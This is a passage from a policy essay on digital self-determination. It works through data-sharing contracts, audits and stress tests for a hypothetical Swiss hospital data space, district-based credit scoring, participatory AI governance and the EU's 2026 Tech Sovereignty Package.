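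In the fourth phase, operators run stress tests, rehearsals of situations that could break the rules. The GovLab's *Options for Stress Testing Digital Self-Determination* groups them under the four principles from the Swiss code. In a "consent revocation flood", testers send a large batch of consent withdrawals across at least two organisations. They try to read the data as usual and check dashboards, stored copies and models for continued use. The withdrawals should take effect within hours. The test is demanding and useful because a withdrawal does not protect a patient if it reaches the hospital but not a laboratory that holds a copy of the hospital's data. Its real-world precedents come from outside data spaces and include e-mail unsubscribe lists and stopped card payments.

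### One refusal, followed through

In an invented example, a Swiss canton's hospitals want to share treatment records with a university through a data space. A randomly selected panel of residents accepts research use but refuses commercial resale, much as one would expect from the Canadian findings.

The refusal must first be written into a contract. The roadmap's model data sharing agreement adapts a subscription template from the Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property. According to The GovLab's *List of Governance Instruments in Data Spaces*, the institute's templates cover technical data and exclude personal data unless it is fully anonymous. The hospitals would therefore have to anonymise the records before using the agreement, and identifiable health data needs other terms. But the agreement could still restrict how the university uses the anonymous records, in line with the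 residents' wishes. Such a restriction would go beyond the German right of 1983.

On the cover sheet, the hospitals would tick "Research-only", "No Commercial Use of the Covered Data" and "No Distribution of the Covered Data". Under the main text, use of the data by the university and anyone it supplies with the data "shall be limited by the Restrictions", and a breach ends the agreement automatically. The institute's template already contained all these terms before Verhulst and his colleagues adapted it.

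They also ban using the data in ways that create "foreseeable Harm or Misalignment". Misalignment includes outcomes that contradict the legitimate expectations of communities in the data, and the panel's refusal would be good evidence of those expectations. But under the definition, misalignment "is not a stand-alone restriction outside the agreed process". A sale that broke only this clause might lead to no more than a review, so the ticked boxes protect the residents better than the language of self-determination does.

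Even the boxes leave some uses unclear. The agreement defines commercial use as use "primarily intended" to bring in money or commercial advantage, so the university could argue that a study with a drug company was primarily research. It might also train a diagnostic program on the records and sell the program. A separate box forbids commercial use of results, but the hospitals would need to know whether the residents meant to refuse that too. A panel asked only about "resale" may never have discussed it.

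Next, the hospitals would enforce the refusal with access controls. They could give accounts to named researchers, log every request and block bulk downloads. OpenSAFELY, an English health data platform, goes further by letting researchers analyse patient records without access to the raw data. Such controls make it hard to sell a copy of the records, but they cannot stop a researcher from taking what she has learned to a company.

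An audit might catch some of what the controls miss. Under an optional clause, the hospitals may inspect the university's books, databases and results up to once a year. They could look for payments from companies or copies of the data outside the research group. The roadmap adds to this clause a requirement that audits be proportionate and disrupt the university as little as possible, which protects the university more than the residents.

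For the stress test, suppose that the data space recently approved a project involving a drug company. In a "decision provenance drill", staff would have to reconstruct that decision within four hours, including who was responsible, their reasons and which version of the rules they applied. They would also write an explanation that ordinary readers can follow, and answer a mock appeal within five working days. The drill would show whether staff had used a version of the rules from before the residents' refusal. It would not necessarily expose a bad decision, because an approval of resale could get full marks if it was well documented.

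The revocation flood would only partly work. Once the records are truly anonymous, the hospitals cannot find and withdraw one patient's entry. They could still withdraw permission for a whole dataset or purpose, such as any project with a commercial partner. Anonymisation therefore preserves the collective side of digital self-determination, but not a patient's ability to change her mind later.

The residents are not parties to the contract, so they also depend on the hospitals to enforce it. Either the hospitals or the university may suspend access if they see a risk of harm, but the residents cannot. If both parties later decided that resale would pay for a new scanner, they could agree to change the restrictions. To prevent this, the data space could require an oversight committee of residents to approve any change. That would put the residents on the top level of the ladder, which requires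 the hospitals to give up some control.

The panel, the audits and the tests would also cost money every year. Verhulst and colleagues warn that treating digital self-determination as a one-off expense leaves it short of funds. An optional clause in their model agreement would make it harder to raise the money from users, because it limits the subscription fee to the direct costs of making the data available. A residents' panel would be hard to count as one of those costs, so the hospitals or the taxpayer would probably have to pay. They may have more urgent expenses, such as improving data quality. A 2025 study that digitalswitzerland commissioned with the Swiss Data Alliance counted more than a hundred data-sharing initiatives in Switzerland. Many fell short of their potential, and poor data quality was among the main reasons.

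## AI systems and technological sovereignty, 2025 and 2026

The roadmap keeps consent and adds contracts, panels and audits, which is in line with a change in how Verhulst presents his principle. In 2023 he examined consent, ownership and the other rival principles and found them all inadequate. In *Situating Digital Self-Determination*, Marcucci and Verhulst still call the models based on consent, ownership and sovereignty "insufficient", but present digital self-determination as a "complementary and necessary evolution" of them. They argue that the older models often rest on a static, individualistic idea of control. This criticism fits consent and ownership well, since one person usually decides once about his or her own data, but it fits sovereignty less well because a state or a people holds it.

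Marcucci and Verhulst also compare their principle with approaches based on risk, compliance, ethical principles and justice. Suppose a hospital wants software to decide which patients doctors see first. A regulator might ask how much harm a mistake could do, and a compliance officer might ask whether the hospital had followed the law. An ethicist might ask whether the software was fair, and a campaigner might ask whether poorer patients would wait longer. All four could answer without speaking to a patient, whereas digital self-determination would give patients a continuing role in the decision.

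If the principle is to complement the other approaches, it needs a rule for when it conflicts with them. If patients wanted software that the law prohibited, the law would prevail. But if they rejected software that was lawful and likely to save lives, it is unclear whether the hospital should comply.

### From data to AI systems

In *Advancing Agency*, Marcucci and Verhulst widen the idea of an agency asymmetry, which in 2023 concerned decisions about using data. It now means that people lack a meaningful part in shaping "the data and AI systems that inform decisions that impact their lives". For example, patients could be content with how a hospital handles their records and still want a say in whether its software favours the sickest or those most likely to recover.

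Marcucci and Verhulst want to apply digital self-determination throughout the life cycle of an AI system, and they keep the four kinds of implementation from 2023. Their examples are data stewardship, participatory audits and inclusive policy instruments. In the hospital, a steward might keep unsuitable records out of the training data. Patients might help auditors choose what to test, such as whether the software underrates pain reported by women. A policy might require the hospital to consult patients before it buys AI software.

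They blame agency asymmetry for many harms, including opaque algorithms, marginalisation and ecological damage. The link to marginalisation is the most plausible. Opacity has other causes, because even the engineers who build a large neural network cannot fully explain its outputs, and inviting patients to meetings about its design would not change that. Ecological damage fits the principle even less well. Villagers who lose their water to a data centre deserve a say, but their complaint has nothing to do with data about them.

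In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that reducing the harm AI does to marginalised groups requires fundamentally redesigning how developers produce AI.

### A score for someone who supplied no data

People who control their own data still have little protection against conclusions drawn from other people's data. In the roadmap, Verhulst and colleagues point out that aggregated and anonymised data still affects people through risk scores, classifications and predictions of behaviour. These outputs influence which services people can get, and may be hard to see or challenge under data protection law.

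Suppose a bank has lent money to 5,000 people in one district, and 400 of them failed to repay. It removes the names and builds a model that assigns anyone living there an 8 percent risk of default, twice the figure for the rest of the city. A woman who has never borrowed moves into the district and applies for a loan. The bank needs only her address to charge her a higher rate. None of her data went into the model, so she has no data to withdraw from it.

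The newcomer could even be worse off if her neighbours controlled their own data. If 1,000 of the borrowers who repaid had withdrawn their records before the bank removed the names, the model's data would have included 400 defaults among 4,000 people, and her score would then be 10 percent.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This may let her contest her own result, but a reviewer who checked the bank's arithmetic would find it correct. Her objection is to scoring people by district at all, and she needs a say over the model to change that.

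The roadmap's model data sharing agreement would recognise her interest, because it defines digital self-determination as covering anyone "whose interests may be affected" by the data, not only the people the data describes. It also forbids the recipient to profile identifiable groups "unless explicitly authorized and supported by appropriate safeguards". But that clause does not specify who gives the authorisation, which would most likely be the organisation supplying the data. The agreement also would not apply to this bank, because the bank used its own loan records.

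Verhulst and colleagues also want data spaces to look for unjustified disparities between groups, which they note depends on lawful access to information about group membership. To learn whether its score penalises an ethnic minority, the bank may need to know its customers' ethnicity, which some would rather not reveal.

### Withdrawal after training

The borrowers have data to withdraw, but withdrawing it achieves much less once the bank has trained its model, because deleting a record from the database doesn't change the model. Even if the bank retrained the model without one defaulter's record, the district's score would fall only from 8 to 7.98 percent.

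The roadmap's test of mass withdrawals also covers models, but the suggested remedies deal mainly with stored copies, exported files and scheduled jobs, which engineers can find and stop. To remove a record's influence from a trained model with certainty, engineers would have to retrain the model without that record or stop using the model.

The model agreement is more lenient. When it ends, the recipient must delete, return or lock away the data but may keep its "Results", as long as nobody can use them to reconstruct or infer that data. That term is broad enough to include a trained model. A bank that had obtained anonymised loan records under this agreement could therefore keep using a model trained on them to score the district. The clause protects the borrowers' privacy but gives them no influence over what the model does.

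Regulators can go further and order a company to delete its models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, as well as photos it had wrongly kept. But the commission had accused Everalbum of deceiving its users. Borrowers who had simply changed their minds would have a much weaker case, so they need to influence the model before the bank trains it.

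### Who speaks and who has to listen

Somebody has to speak for the people affected, which is easiest where a community already has institutions. The Liverpool City Region's data cooperative holds residents' assemblies on data and AI, and Māori organisations have set their own protocols for language data. But the text used to train a language model may come from millions of people in many countries who have never formed a group. A model can also create groups whose members don't know they have anything in common, for example by giving the same score to customers with old phones who shop at night.

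The roadmap advises operators to consider "representative structures" when a group is large or scattered, which leaves the operator to choose who represents the people affected.

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, discuss nine participatory projects that represent people in very different ways. The PRISM project surveyed 1,500 people internationally and found cultural disagreements about AI. A developer can learn what people think from a survey like this, but the respondents have no mandate to speak for anyone else, and the developer still decides whose views to follow. In another project, African language speakers and researchers created datasets and benchmarks for machine translation in more than 30 languages. Outsiders later repackaged some of the community's work as commercial assets.

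The WeBuildAI project offers better evidence that participation can improve a system. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff designed an algorithm for allocating donations. When researchers tested it on past data, it directed more donations to organisations serving poor communities with limited access to food than people had. Participants also reported trusting the decisions more. But they all already had a connection to the donation scheme, which existed to help people, whereas a bank has less reason to let strangers redesign a profitable model.

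Procurement is the roadmap's most practical way to influence developers. A public body can write audit rights, record-keeping requirements and exit conditions into its contracts. The hospital could refuse to buy triage software unless the vendor accepted a participatory audit, and a vendor that wanted the contract would probably agree. Procurement does not help the newcomer with a bank that builds its own model.

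In Taiwan, ministries must respond formally to a proposal on the vTaiwan platform if it wins enough public support. A similar duty might force a bank to explain why it scores people by district, but the bank could then continue to do so.

### A right to AI

Mushkani and colleagues want the public to have authority over AI itself. They adapt the "right to the city", the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's claim that residents should shape urban life together instead of leaving it to experts and markets. This right would cover a system's objectives, data and permitted risks. They distinguish it from the narrower rights to get an explanation or contest a decision. The newcomer would qualify just because the bank's model affects her. This is simpler than Verhulst's approach, which starts from data about people and has to be extended to include her.

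They argue that AI is now infrastructure, like utilities or schools, because it affects much of society, plays an essential part in daily life and requires collective management. The first two reasons are easy to accept for systems that help decide who gets credit or a job. The third nearly assumes the conclusion, since critics of their proposal dispute that the public should manage AI collectively.

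Mushkani and colleagues also argue that society produces data collectively and should own it the same way, for instance through cooperatives or data trusts, which manage data on a community's behalf. Verhulst rejected collective ownership in 2023, partly because no clear law supported it. Mushkani and colleagues face the same legal obstacle, since they accept that their model needs legally enforceable ownership structures.

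They arrange control of AI on four levels. At the first and lowest, people are only consumers. At the second, companies take some account of feedback. At the third, governments set binding rules, and at the fourth, citizens govern through bodies such as assemblies and data trusts. They place government below citizen control because central rules may not reflect local knowledge. Yet an elected parliament has a mandate from millions of voters, while an assembly may have only a few dozen members. In fields such as health care and aviation, they would let communities set the goals and specialists settle the technical details.

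Some critics believe that competition will make companies responsible. Mushkani and colleagues reply that markets neglect people with little money to spend. Others prefer state regulation and worry that citizen bodies would lack expertise, fragment the rules and amplify local prejudice. The authors answer that central regulation could maintain common standards and mediation could settle disputes. That may not be enough for the newcomer, because residents of richer districts benefit from the bank's scoring and could outvote the residents of hers. She might need a law against the scoring more than a seat in an assembly. Mushkani and colleagues also leave open who would pay for all this participation.

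### State control and people's agency

In *The Triad of Tech Sovereignty*, Verhulst and Otero apply the argument to European industrial policy. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented a package to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Digital Watch's *The EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power* lists four measures: two proposed laws (the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act), a strategy for open-source software, and a roadmap for digital technology and AI in energy. The Commission wants to triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, thinks adoption is unlikely before the end of 2027.

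Verhulst and Otero judge the package against three problems. The first is dependency, since a foreign power can exploit Europe's reliance on its infrastructure. The second is openness, which others can use to extract value. For example, a foreign company might train a product on data that European hospitals had published, then sell the product to those hospitals. This concern is a notable change of emphasis for Verhulst, whose main complaint in 2023 was that organisations shared too little data. The third is agency, since the people most affected by technical systems often have the least say in them.

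In their view, the package does a good deal to address dependency and pays growing attention to openness, but neglects agency. Moving concentrated power from foreign to European companies would solve the geopolitical problem but not the democratic one. If the bank moved its model from an American cloud to a European one, the newcomer would still pay the higher rate.

The Commission has a serious case for reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, argues that Europe cannot rely on others for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids (ITPro, *The EU is charting a course to digital independence*). According to Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief*, Europe imports over 80 percent of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank,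 explains that the cloud law would exclude foreign providers from some government contracts to guard against spying and a "kill switch", the power to cut off a service from abroad. The Commission estimates that this would affect 1 to 10 percent of government cloud contracts.

A patients' panel would have little real control over triage software that a foreign government could switch off, so agency may sometimes require sovereignty. Verhulst and colleagues accept this in the roadmap, where they describe digital sovereignty as a stable foundation for digital self-determination.

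In *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, Küsters, Eckhardt and Kullas call the package the Commission's "most coherent attempt" yet to address technological dependence, but warn that excluding competitors would only postpone Europe's problems. Project Syndicate's *The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty* calls for equally ambitious action against market concentration. With more competition, the newcomer might find a cheaper loan, but rival banks could all score her district the same way.

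It is also a little unfair to expect an industrial programme to cover what other laws are meant to cover. For example, the European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 gives patients rights to see and correct their health data, check who has accessed it and opt out of some uses. But according to the roadmap, that regulation also lacks robust ways for citizens to influence ongoing decisions about health data, so Verhulst's complaint applies to more than the package.

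International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, quotes the EU's definition of technological sovereignty as its own capacity to act independently while staying open to global networks. According to the roadmap, the Swiss government similarly holds that a state has digital sovereignty if it can carry out its public duties in the digital sphere and monitor what happens there. Digital self-determination, by contrast, concerns the influence that individuals and communities have over data about them. Māori data sovereignty is closer to this idea, despite its name, because it gives control to a people.

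Verhulst and his colleagues draw the contrast too sharply in one respect. The 1966 covenants give self-determination to peoples, who usually exercise it through a state, so an elected government that frees its hospitals from foreign control is arguably exercising it on its citizens' behalf. The contrast matters most when the government ignores the people its systems affect, as it might if a welfare office adopted the bank's method of scoring by district.

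Procurement could serve both aims. To protect the state, the Cloud and AI Development Act would limit who can win some government contracts. European lawmakers could add a right for patients or benefit claimants to take part in audits of the systems bought under those contracts.
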